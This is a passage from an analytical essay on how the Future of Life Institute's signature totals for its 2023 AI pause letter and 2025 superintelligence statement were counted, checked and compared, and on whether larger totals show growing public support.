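| None | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 | 3% |
| Light (removes 50% of false, 2% of genuine) | 1,500 | 95,060 | 96,560 | 1.6% |
| Medium (removes 80% of false, 10% of genuine) | 600 | 87,300 | 87,900 | 0.7% |
| Strict (removes 95% of false, 30% of genuine) | 150 | 67,900 | 68,050 | 0.2% |

The same 97,000 people support the petition in every row. Stricter checking lowers the count without any change in support, so two equally popular petitions could report 100,000 and 68,050 signatures. A fall in a published total, such as the superintelligence statement's, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

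A cleaner list can give a less accurate count. Without any check, the total is 3,000 too high. With the medium check it is 9,100 too low, because 9,700 of the 12,100 entries removed were genuine. In this example, a check that catches 80 percent of the false entries makes the total more accurate only if it removes fewer than about 3.7 percent of the genuine ones. The light check comes closest to the real figure, at 440 below it, because the false entries it misses nearly offset the genuine ones it removes.

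The best way to check signatures depends on what the list is for. An organiser who wants to know how many people signed should worry about losing real signers at least as much as about counting fake ones, while one who wants readers to trust each name should accept a lower total. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted both, which is a good reason for separate levels of checking.

The share of false entries can also be much higher among famous names than on the list as a whole, because pranksters prefer famous names. Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 entries carry famous names and half of those are false. The medium check would leave 90 genuine famous names and 20 false ones, so about 18 percent of the famous names would be false, compared with 0.7 percent of the whole list. At 15 minutes each, staff could contact all 110 people in under 30 hours, while contacting everyone on the list of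 87,900 would take one full-time employee about 11 years.

The percentages in the example are guesses. FLI could replace them with figures based on data with fairly little effort. It knows how many people submitted the form and never confirmed, and it could phone or write to a random sample of the published signers to estimate how many are false. It has not published either figure for the 2023 letter or the 2025 statement.

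### Who drops out, and what signers give up

A check is unlikely to remove people at random. Requiring a work address excludes the self-employed and the retired, and a link that expires after 20 minutes is most likely to exclude people who rarely look at their email. A stricter check can therefore make a list look more academic or more professional than the people who tried to sign it.

Privacy concerns deter others. OpenLetter.net publicly shows the domain of each signer's email address and the addresses of any social media profiles they have linked. According to its *Privacy Policy*, the service remembers this information and displays it on every open letter the person signs there. A company domain reveals the signer's employer, though most people use a domain like gmail.com, which reveals nothing. Hiding these details would make it harder for strangers to judge whether a signer is real.

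Organisers face a similar trade-off over how long to keep data. OpenLetter.net keeps information until it decides it no longer needs it. The Leiden organisers delete the full email address after a short moderation period, but keep some link to it to spot duplicates. Deletion protects signers if someone breaks into the database. It could also hinder the organisers' procedure for disputed names, which involves writing to the address used for signing, because that address may be gone if someone discovers a false entry in their name a year later.

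## What the published totals count

The published totals for both of FLI's texts have sometimes fallen, even though signatories rarely withdraw. In the summer of 2026, two of FLI's websites showed totals for the same statement that differed by more than 60,000 signatures.

### The pause letter's totals

The earliest count, over 1,100 signatures, is from the morning after the embargo. It appeared in Kahn's (2023) Fortune story, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, time-stamped 6:34 a.m. on 29 March. Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. Vice's story from about the same time opened with a count of more than 30,000, and both FLI and The Guardian (2023) were using the 30,000 figure in September.

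| Date | Total | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| Within about a week of the launch | more than 30,000 | Vice |
| September 2023 | more than 30,000 | FLI's statement on the letter's six-month mark; The Guardian |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Saved copy of the letter's page, Future of Life Institute |
| 30 May 2026 | 31,810 | Saved copy of the open letters index, Future of Life Institute |
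| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Saved copy of the letter's page, Future of Life Institute |

Reuters and Vice seem to contradict each other, since one reported about 17 times as many signatures as the other. Vice's story says the letter came out "on Tuesday" and mentions a press conference "on Wednesday", so its reporter probably wrote it that same week, within days of the Reuters story.

The totals most likely differ because Reuters used the number of names displayed and Vice the number submitted, since FLI was holding back new names at the time. If FLI told Vice how many entries the form had received, about 28,000 of them, or 94 percent, had not yet appeared on the page. One person spending half a minute on each would need about six weeks to read them, so the page could have lagged far behind the form for some time even if several people shared the work.

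Vice may simply have updated its opening sentence later without changing the days of the week, or someone may have typed an extra zero.

FLI's own FAQs do little to clarify the totals. Their counts of chief executives and professors are together too high to fit within Reuters' total but would make up only about 10 percent of the later 31,810, so they probably date from after Reuters' report. Reuters' total and FLI's count of chief executives are both "over 1,800", which is an odd coincidence, and one could be a garbled version of the other.

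If Vice's figure was right, the letter's total rose by fewer than 3,700 in the three years after its first week or so, since the highest recorded total is 33,705. The number of late signers could be higher if FLI's checks removed many early entries, because new signatures would have offset the removals.

The drop from 33,705 to 31,810 is harder to explain. Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, saved a copy of the letter's page showing 33,705 signatures in February 2026, almost three years after the launch. By August the page showed 31,810, a loss of 1,895, or 5.6 percent. FLI may have cleaned the list in the spring of 2026. People can also ask FLI to correct or remove an entry, but nearly 1,900 people are unlikely to have done so within a few months.

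The copy of the Future of Life Institute's index from 30 May 2026 seems to be an older version of the page, because it doesn't list the superintelligence statement and its newest letter is from February 2024. If so, FLI was showing 31,810 both before and after it showed 33,705. That makes a clean-up less likely, since removing names would be very unlikely to bring the list back to exactly its earlier number. FLI may keep two numbers for the letter, for example one for all accepted entries and one for published names, and different pages may have used different ones at different times. A saved copy can also contain a number that was already out of date when someone saved it.

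For most purposes, it matters little which of the two totals is correct. Both are below the 34,378 signatures that the same index gives for FLI's letter on autonomous weapons, so the pause letter was not FLI's most-signed letter even before 2025.

### The superintelligence statement's totals

The first public counts in 2025 were much smaller than the later ones. Launch reports gave roughly 700 to 850 names, mostly people FLI had invited. *Tech Leaders Push for Global Ban on “Superintelligence” AI* (2025), from the South African news site The Common Sense, gave more than 850. Among later reports, Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* gave more than 1,300 "and counting", and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* gave more than 2,000. By that evening, FLI was advertising over 15,000.

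The total kept rising through October. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures a few days after the launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed, gave a figure of 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, which another blog excerpted on 27 October. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 shortly afterwards.

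FLI itself published the next two totals. Its 1 November newsletter put the number of signatures at about 65,000. A month later, FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* reported that the statement had collected more than 120,000 "in just over one month".

| Date | Total | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October 2025, at launch | more than 850 | The Common Sense |
| Soon after launch | more than 1,300 | Gizmodo |
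| Soon after launch | more than 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
| 22 October, 6:10 p.m. | more than 15,000 | Social media post, Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | more than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| By 27 October | 32,214 | *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* |
| Late October | over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| 1 November | about 65,000 | Newsletter, Future of Life Institute |
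| 1 December | more than 120,000 | Newsletter, Future of Life Institute |
| April 2026 | 70,008 | The statement's own site |
| 17 June 2026 | 134,015 | FLI's main site, Future of Life Institute |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō | The statement's own site, Future of Life Institute |
| 3 August 2026 | 134,015 | FLI's main site, Future of Life Institute |

Some of the October totals differ only because they were taken at different times. The Common Sense published its story on 27 October, five days after the launch, but used the number from the launch. That number and the total in Mowshowitz's essay differed by a factor of 38, though both were correct for the times they described.

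Timing can't explain every difference. *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), a post on a personal blog, gave the total as 3,193 at noon on 23 October. In almost any time zone, that is later than FLI's post about 15,000 signatures. The blog is a weak source and may have copied an old number, but such a precise figure probably came from a page somewhere. Perhaps 3,193 was the displayed total and 15,000 the submitted one, as may have happened in 2023. If there were only 5,000 Ekō signatures, they can't account for the whole difference, because adding them to 3,193 gives only 8,193.

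About 55,000 signatures arrived in November, or roughly 1,800 a day, although most of the news stories had appeared in the statement's first week. FLI was still promoting the statement to more than 60,000 newsletter subscribers, and a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations asked viewers to sign. An email from Ekō to its members could have brought in many more. Automated or repeated entries could also have produced growth like this, and the published totals don't distinguish them from real signers.

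### The gap between 134,015 and 70,008

The total of 134,015 appears in a box of related letters on FLI's main website. The statement's own website showed 70,008 in April 2026, which is 48 percent lower. The latest figure there is 71,390, from 26 July, while FLI's main site still showed 134,015 a week later.

Neither FLI nor Ekō appears to have explained the difference. FLI's newsletters *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), *DoW vs. Anthropic*, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* and *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, which run from December 2025 to June 2026, neither give a total for the statement nor mention a recount. The headlines and summaries in FLI's newsletter archive, which covers issues up to 5 November 2026, don't mention a recount either. The lack of any mention is weak evidence, since a newsletter about the month's events has little reason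 to discuss a web counter, and FLI would have even less reason to publicise the change if it had lost half its signatures.

At least four things could have produced the gap, and each would have left different traces.

FLI may have purged signatures that failed a check. If so, the total would have dropped sharply, probably within a day or two, and the public list would have lost the same number of names. The invited signatories would have stayed. The removed signatures would probably have been added close together, because someone with a script can add thousands in an afternoon. November 2025 would be the obvious month to look at.

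Removing 48 percent of entries would have been drastic. Under the invented error rates used earlier, the medium check would remove that share only if about 54 percent of entries were false. The strict check would do so if about 27 percent were false, because it also removes many more real signers.

FLI may not have been looking for fakes, though. If it emailed everyone months later to ask for confirmation, tens of thousands of real supporters could have dropped out of the count because they ignored the email. Some would have confirmed eventually, raising the total a little. The increase of 1,382 between April and July fits this explanation, but ordinary new signers would explain it equally well.

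FLI may have first counted all of Ekō's signatures and later counted only 5,000 of them, which would have lowered the combined total without changing the number from FLI's own form. If the April figure already included the 5,000, FLI's form had supplied 65,008 signatures by then. Ekō would have had to supply about 69,000 to bring the total to 134,015, making it the source of slightly more than half the signatures rather than 7 percent.

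This is easy to test in principle, because if it's true, Ekō's petition page would have shown about 69,000 in early 2026. It would also help to explain November, since a group that can email its own members doesn't depend on news coverage. If Ekō checked its signatures less, as plex guessed on launch day, FLI would have had a motive for the change. But the line under the counter describes the 5,000 as coming from Ekō's petition and doesn't suggest that FLI left any out.

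The figure of 65,008 is very close to the total FLI announced on 1 November. This is probably a coincidence, because the counter seems to have included Ekō's signatures in October too.

Duplicate signatures can't plausibly account for the whole gap, though some people may have signed on both sites or twice on one of them. If 70,008 people had produced all 134,015 signatures and nobody signed more than twice, 91 percent of them would have had to sign twice.

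A software error is more plausible. If FLI's system had counted every signature twice, correcting the error would have reduced the total from 134,015 to about 67,000, and the April figure is within 5 percent of that. However, 134,015 is odd, so the system can't have counted every signature exactly twice.

The earlier totals are a bigger problem for this explanation. If the doubling began in November, the true total on 1 December would have been about 60,000, less than the 65,000 that FLI had announced a month before. The doubling would therefore have had to begin early on, and the statement would have had only about 32,500 signatures at the end of October. Partial double counting, such as importing one batch of signatures several times, would avoid this problem, but it would leave large groups of identical entries in FLI's records.

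It is also possible that the signature count never fell. FLI's main site very probably shows an old number, because it listed exactly 134,015 in both June and August while people were still signing. Its figure for a 2024 letter to world leaders also stayed the same, at 2,672, although a two-year-old letter may have had no new signers. If someone at FLI enters these numbers by hand, that could explain why they didn't change.

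An old number on the main site explains why the two sites don't match, but not why the statement's own site was far below the 120,000 that FLI announced in December. To explain that gap, the low figures, 70,008 and 71,390, would both have to be out of date. They lie between FLI's totals for 1 November and 1 December, so a counter that rose from one total to the other would have passed through them, probably in early November. Some web pages are stored with a number already in them and load the current one only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code, so a saved copy can show a number that is months old.

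If this happened, anyone who opened the statement's page in an ordinary browser in July 2026 would have seen at least 134,015 signatures. But the number changed between April and July, which weakens this explanation. It would mean that a slightly less outdated number replaced an outdated one. This is possible if the copies came from different stored versions, but it is an awkward assumption.

FLI could also have used two counts from the start, giving submitted totals in its newsletters and displayed totals on the statement's site. The 120,000 and the 70,008 would then both be correct, and the 3,193 from the day after the launch would also fit. If so, there should be a large and lasting backlog, or many people who never confirmed their email addresses.

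Several of these explanations could be true at once. FLI might have removed 30,000 doubtful entries, stopped counting some of Ekō's and forgotten to update its main site. Copies of the statement's page saved between December 2025 and April 2026 would narrow the possibilities. A sudden drop would probably mean a purge, a new counting rule or the correction of an error. A total that stayed near 70,000 throughout would suggest that FLI's newsletters were using another count. FLI could settle the question by adding a sentence under the counter to explain the total.

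### How the choice of figures changes the ratio

These discrepancies matter most when someone divides one total by the other. The statement has 2.1 to 4.2 times as many signatures as the pause letter, which has 31,810, depending on the figure used for 2025.

| Figure used for the 2025 statement | Divided by 31,810 | Divided by 33,705 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66,390 (the statement's own site in July 2026, without Ekō) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
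| 71,390 (the same, with Ekō) | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 134,015 (FLI's main site) | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Leaving out Ekō makes the comparison somewhat fairer, because the pause letter had only FLI's form, but it changes the ratio very little if the 5,000 figure is roughly right. Using the pause letter's higher total lowers each ratio by only about 6 percent. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unexplained 64,007 signatures, which are about twice the pause letter's total.

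A visitor to the pause letter's page is likely to get the highest ratio, about 4.2, because that page shows both 31,810 and 134,015. The total on the statement's own site gives a ratio of 2.2. Until FLI explains the gap, a writer comparing the letter and the statement should give both ratios, or at least say which site the number came from and when.

Early figures are even less reliable for this purpose. The 2025 statement looks about a quarter smaller than the pause letter at launch if we compare the 850 names in The Common Sense with Kahn's 1,100, but almost 14 times as large if we use FLI's 15,000 from the same evening. The 850 figure comes from before the public had really started signing, and the 15,000 figure from after most of a day.

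How the two texts compare after several days depends on which 2023 report is correct. The 32,214 signatures Mowshowitz reported for the statement are about 18 times the 1,800 that Reuters reported for the pause letter on 31 March 2023, but only slightly more than the 30,000 that Vice reported. If Vice was right, the two texts collected signatures at about the same pace in their first few days. The difference in their totals would then have arisen almost entirely afterwards, when the pause letter nearly stopped growing and the statement's reported total doubled by 1 November and almost doubled again by 1 December.

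## Whether a larger total shows more support

Even on the lowest current figures, the superintelligence statement has about twice as many signatures as the pause letter. That makes a simple argument tempting: more people signed in 2025, so support for restraining AI grew. For the conclusion to follow, five other things would have to be true:

- The entries on both lists are distinct, real people.
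- Signing meant the same thing both times.
- About as many people had the chance to sign each text.
- The two totals cover comparable periods.
- The signers represent some known population, such as American adults or AI researchers.

Campaigners often treat a signature count as evidence of public support. Ekō tells visitors to its 2026 petition, *Say No To Reckless AI*, that with one million signatures "we'll have a powerful public mandate". The form asks for each signer's country, so the signatures could come from anywhere, and it is unclear which public would be giving the mandate.

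### How many entries would have to be false

False names are the weakest objection to the argument, though the fake Altman and Gates entries of 2023 make them the obvious one. If all 31,810 entries on the pause letter are genuine, 39,580 of the 71,390 on the statement's own site, or about 55 percent, would have to be false or duplicates for that list to contain no more real people. Any false entries on the pause letter would raise that percentage. If 5 percent of the letter's names were false, it would rise to about 58 percent.

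The margin depends on which totals are right. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote about the pause letter for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023, reported over 50,000 signatures within two months. That is far above any figure FLI has shown since.

| 2025 total | 2023 total | Share of 2025 entries that would have to be bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71,390 | 31,810 | 55% |
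| 66,390 (without Ekō) | 31,810 | 52% |
| 134,015 | 31,810 | 76% |
| 71,390 | 50,000 | 30% |
| 134,015 | 50,000 | 63% |

The 30 percent row, which looks the most worrying, probably compares two different kinds of count. The 50,000 is most likely the number of forms submitted, and FLI later displayed fewer than two thirds of them. If so, the right comparison is the number submitted in 2025. If 134,015 is that number, the 2025 statement keeps its lead unless at least 63 percent of its entries are bad.

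A bad share above 50 percent would normally be very unlikely, but one possible explanation for the fall from 134,015 to about 70,000 is that nearly half the raw 2025 entries were bad and FLI removed them. In that case, the 71,390 would be the entries left after the removal, and there would be less reason to expect 55 percent of them to be bad.

More people very probably did sign in 2025. The harder problems begin once we accept that.

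### What the pause letter's signers meant

Gary Marcus and Emad Mostaque both had reservations about the pause letter they signed. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that such reservations were normal among the early signers.

Researchers emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer from MIT. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 contributed, 21 in conversation and 16 in writing. The researchers asked each contributor, in effect, why they had signed.

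Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

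Some people signed the 2023 pause letter despite their doubts because they wanted to slow the race between AI companies, or at least get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted regulators to act and said that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

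Their fears varied just as much. Most talked about misinformation, phishing, lost jobs or people growing attached to chatbots, and did not share the letter's concern about catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said of his decision to sign that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge most of the study's limits. The sample is small, and people with complicated feelings about the letter may have been keener to reply. More importantly, the interviewees were experts, most of whom FLI had approached in person. The study did not include interviews with the tens of thousands who signed through the form, who had usually heard of the text as "the pause letter" and may have wanted a literal pause.

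Even so, the interviews show that the total can't be read as the number of people who wanted what the letter asked for. If someone who rejects almost every line can be on the list, the total is only an upper limit on how many signers wanted it. The total also leaves out people who wanted a pause but refused to sign because of some other line.

### What the 2025 statement's signers meant

Zvi Mowshowitz is an example of that second group, although his objections went beyond a line or two. He declined to sign in 2023 because he thought the letter deeply flawed, but signed in 2025. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he read the new text as a request only that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions, not as a call to pause. He added that if the statement's critics were right that superintelligence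 is years away, a reasonable version of the policy would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

He signed the 2025 statement but not the 2023 letter, so his signature adds only to the later total, but it doesn't show that he had come to favour a pause. If anything, his opinion of the pause letter fell. He was glad at first that it existed, but by 2025 he considered that a mistake, because opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

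FLI made a similar distinction in Hardin's launch release, which described the signers as asking for controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". The pause letter, by contrast, had asked for a halt that would apply even to systems far short of superintelligence.

Other people read the 2025 statement as far stronger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a petition on Change.org, says the signers want "an immediate global ban". FLI's text doesn't contain the word "immediate".

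The sharpest dispute was over the condition that scientists must first agree superintelligence is safe. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it, and said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply opposed superintelligence forever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised, because he imagined the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Changing a few words could evidently gain some signers and lose others, even if nobody's view of AI changed.

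Length matters for the same reason. Vardi shows that some people sign despite their objections, but a 30-word sentence surely gives readers less to dislike than a 600-word letter. In an invented example, suppose that a long letter makes ten claims, a short statement makes two, and each claim puts off 5 percent of the people who would otherwise sign. The letter keeps about 60 percent of its potential signers and the statement about 90 percent, so the statement gets about 1.5 times as many signatures from equally sympathetic readers.

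Nearly all the signers of both the letter and the statement were probably uneasy about how fast companies were developing AI. The two totals measure roughly the same thing if "support" means only that unease, but not if it means support for a pause or a ban.

### How many people had the chance to sign

Differences in exposure do the most damage to the argument. A simple model shows why. The number of signatures equals the number of people reached, times the share of them who agree, times the share of those who go on to sign. Here are two invented campaigns:

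| | People reached | Share who agree | Share of those who sign | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First campaign | 10 million | 50% | 0.64% | 32,000 |
| Second campaign | 30 million | 40% | 0.6% | 72,000 |

The count more than doubles even though agreement falls by ten percentage points. Reaching three times as many people more than makes up for the lower agreement and the slightly lower rate of signing.

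The model also limits how much of the actual increase a change of opinion could explain. The statement's 71,390 signatures are 2.24 times the pause letter's 31,810. If reach and the rate of signing had stayed the same, agreement would have had to rise to 2.24 times its earlier level. Since agreement cannot exceed 100 percent, it would have had to start below 45 percent, or below 24 percent if the statement's total is 134,015. Reach has no comparable limit in practice, since one popular video can double it.

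Nobody has published the number of people who saw either text. Both got heavy news coverage. In 2025, FLI also had Ekō's help and a wider range of famous signers, who could reach audiences that rarely read about AI. More people probably heard about the statement, though the pause letter had the advantages of being novel and having Elon Musk as a signer.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 call for a global slowdown, has the backing of online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, and most won't see any given video. Still, if one in 4,200 of those subscriptions led to a signature, the campaign would match the statement's 71,390 signatures.

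### What research on online petitions has found

In *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (2013), Hale, Margetts and Yasseri of the Oxford Internet Institute tracked 8,326 petitions between February 2009 and March 2011. The government had promised an official response to any petition with 500 signatures, but 94 percent of the petitions did not reach that number.

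The 534 successful petitions usually reached 500 signatures quickly. The median time was two days, and 230 passed that mark on the day they opened. First-day signatures also predicted the final total. Assuming natural logarithms, the researchers' estimate implies that an extra 1,000 signatures on the first day was associated with a final total about 50 percent higher. This is a correlation, and a petition that people like will do well both on its first day and later.

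The same team then recorded hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions on the next version of the site. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) reported that half of these had only one signature. Petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within three months had needed an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

They described this growth with a short equation:

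N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is the petition's own appeal, and r(t) is the attention that the whole site can still bring to a petition of that age. Each existing signature leads to μ × r(t) new ones during the next hour. After ten hours, r(t) falls to 0.1 percent.

Two features of the equation matter for FLI's totals. The final count is proportional to the number of signatures at the start, so a campaign that opens with twice as many signers ends with twice as many, even if its text is no more appealing. Small differences in appeal also compound. If there were no fading and each signature brought in 0.5 new ones an hour, 100 signatures would grow to about 5,800 in ten hours. If the rate were 20 percent higher, at 0.6 an hour, they would grow to about 11,000, nearly twice as many.

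Yasseri and colleagues concluded that people's awareness of a petition matters more to its success than the influence of whoever shares it. Signing takes so little effort that many people are willing, and the organiser's main problem is reaching them in time. About half of the petition site's users arrived through Facebook or Twitter, where posts soon disappear from view.

The superintelligence statement doesn't fit this pattern well, because its reported total surged in November 2025. If those entries were genuine, somebody probably showed the statement to a new audience. A sudden change in opinions about AI is a much less likely explanation.

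Large differences between petitions are also common. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) covers 10,950 petitions from the 2015–2017 parliament. The largest, which called for a second referendum on leaving the EU, drew 4.15 million signatures. Totals up to 10,000 signatures closely followed a power law, with most petitions very small and a few very large. The fitted curve implies that about three quarters of the petitions that reached 1,000 signatures went on to reach 2,000. It would therefore be unremarkable for one petition on the UK site to have twice as many signatures as another, though FLI's lists are larger and come from a different kind of site.

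### Whether a visible total attracts more signers

Displaying a signature count may also affect how many people sign. Hale and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which people's decisions to take part depended partly on how many others already had. They describe a chain in which a few "starters" sign early, their signatures persuade people who are slightly more cautious, and so on until the petition spreads beyond its creator's friends.

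It is hard to tell whether a large total attracts more signatures or publicity does, because a petition that spreads quickly gains both readers and a more impressive number. The Oxford researchers offered both explanations for the importance of the first day, and in a later study they leaned towards awareness of the petition.

If visible totals attract signers, the pause letter was at a disadvantage, because FLI held back new names during the launch, whereas visitors to the 2025 statement soon saw a counter in the tens of thousands. The fake names may also have put people off. Both effects would have lowered the 2023 total without lowering support for a pause.

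Official targets also make it harder to judge support from totals. On the British sites, signing slowed after a petition passed the number needed for a response or a debate, presumably because supporters felt that no more signatures were needed. FLI's texts have no such target, so signing would not slow for that reason.

### Four petitions on one website

The UK Parliament's petition site avoids several of these problems. According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, only British citizens and UK residents can sign a petition, and each person can sign it only once. Petitions normally stay open for six months. Two petitions, about three years apart, made demands similar to FLI's.

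| Petition | Period | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global moratorium on AI development | Six months from 2023 | 145 |
| Global ban on superintelligence | 20 March to 20 September 2026 | 63 on 3 June |
| Ban on all use of AI in the UK | Closed in August 2026 | 868 |
| Public consultation on AI data centres | Opened 26 October 2026 | 28,882 in November |

The 2023 UK Parliament petition *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* closed with 145 signatures. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* had 63 about halfway through its run. An unofficial site that copies Parliament's counts still showed 56 on 14 July. That number was almost certainly out of date, even though the site is supposed to update roughly every hour. The final count is unclear and could have been above 145.

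Taken at face value, these figures would mean that British support for restraining AI fell by more than half between 2023 and mid-2026, while FLI's totals would mean that support more than doubled. The British comparison is better controlled, because both petitions used the same site and rules and had nearly the same pool of potential signers. But it still can't measure public opinion, because almost nobody in a country of nearly 70 million can have known that either petition existed.

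The other two petitions show this more clearly. *Ban all use of AI in the UK*, on the UK Parliament's petitions website, collected 868 signatures. Anyone who wants to ban every AI program would presumably also oppose superintelligence, so hundreds of likely supporters of Woolley's petition used the same website and didn't sign it, and most of them had probably never seen it.

In October 2026, Pownall's petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, passed 10,000 signatures within three days. Its total of 28,882 was about 460 times the last official figure for Woolley's. Data centres affect people's water, electricity bills and countryside, so some of that difference may well reflect what people care about. But a petition that grows this fast has usually been heavily promoted too, and we can't separate the two effects from the totals alone.

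### Unequal periods and unknown populations

The pause letter has been open since March 2023 and the superintelligence statement only since October 2025. The statement gathered more signatures in much less time, which strengthens the argument that support grew.

Dividing each total by the number of days the text had been open would be a mistaken way to correct for the pause letter's extra years. That gives about 258 signatures a day for the statement up to late July 2026 and 26 for the pause letter up to early August, a ratio of ten to one. Most people sign soon after a launch, so the extra years mainly add days on which hardly anyone signed the pause letter. By 2026 there was also little reason to sign a demand to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, because developers had already trained far more powerful ones.

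Comparing the totals at similar times after launch is fairer. FLI reported more than 120,000 signatures for the statement after about 40 days, and Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 for the pause letter after just under two months. If both figures count submitted signatures, the statement had about 2.4 times as many, close to the ratio of 2.2 between the latest displayed totals. This makes it more believable that the statement's lead is real, but it doesn't help explain the lead.

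The lack of a known population is much harder to fix. Anyone with an internet connection could sign either text, so there is no sensible denominator. Dividing by the world's population would mostly measure how few people had heard of FLI, and the number of AI researchers is the wrong base for a list that includes actors and a retired admiral.

Self-selection would be a problem even with a perfect denominator. People who sign petitions about AI care more about the subject than most, and may differ from other people in age, education and politics. If the 2025 campaign drew in more conservatives through Bannon and Beck, the mix of signers changed along with the number. FLI could learn something the totals don't show by comparing the same group at both dates, for instance by checking how many of the professors who signed in 2023 signed again in 2025.

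### Willingness to be counted

Defenders of these campaigns can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the totals matter because a petition, unlike a poll, shows how many people will act on a view and lets everyone else see them do it. The Future of Life Institute says the 2025 statement's purpose is to create common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* had a similar aim, on the grounds that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

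The mechanism is plausible. A company might have 100 researchers, 60 of whom privately worry about superintelligence. Each of the 60 would speak up only if at least 20 colleagues would too, but believes that only five would, so nobody speaks. An organiser then approaches 30 of them in private, tells them who else is willing, and publishes their names together. The other 30 worried researchers see the list and speak up too. Public opposition has gone from zero to 60 people, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

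If a campaign aims to make a view common knowledge, unequal exposure is hardly a flaw, because many people have to hear about the view. A campaign that reached three times as many people did more of what it set out to do. On this defence, a vague text can also be useful. In the argument that followed the 2025 launch, Scott Alexander defended broad statements of intent because they let people learn that others care before working out specific plans. Max Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which people made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice.

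But common knowledge requires readers to understand what the signers believe. Someone who saw Vardi's name in 2023 would have reasonably but wrongly assumed that he supported most of the letter. The shorter 2025 text leaves less room for that mistake, but the campaigns that cite it show that it still leaves some. Team Human says its one demand is to "slow down AI" and that it is joining the people who signed the superintelligence statement, although FLI had presented those signers as asking for something other than a slowdown. Team Human's own supporters also signed for different reasons, one creator to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation.

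The defence also fits the famous signatories better than it fits the total. FLI's context note refers to "the growing number of experts and public figures" who oppose a rush to superintelligence. As far as anyone can tell, most of the 71,390 signatories are neither. Showing that the number is growing would also require comparing similar groups of experts at different dates.

Willingness to be counted is ambiguous in the same way. If it means the number of signers, it clearly rose, because more people signed the 2025 statement. If it means how likely a sympathetic person is to sign when given the chance, it may have risen or fallen. In the invented campaigns above, that likelihood fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.6 percent, while the count more than doubled. Signatures that came through Ekō may be even weaker evidence if, as some users believed, those names stayed private, because people risk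 less by signing when nobody can see it.

So the reply supports a modest claim, that the 2025 campaign got more people to take a public stand. That can matter politically even if public opinion hasn't changed. Team Human tells visitors that "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares", and politicians do notice large numbers.

Lawmakers don't always need a large petition before they back a cause. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the British parliament signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Woolley's petition for a global ban was still open at the time, and at its last official count, in June, it had fewer signatures than the lawmakers' letter.

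## Other ways to measure support

The lawmakers' letter has an advantage over both of FLI's lists because anyone can look up how many members the British parliament has and work out what share of them signed. Opinion polls and letters open only to the staff of particular companies also produce shares. Matching the names on FLI's two lists would instead show whether the same people signed both.

### FLI's two polls

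The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll three days before it released the superintelligence statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it.

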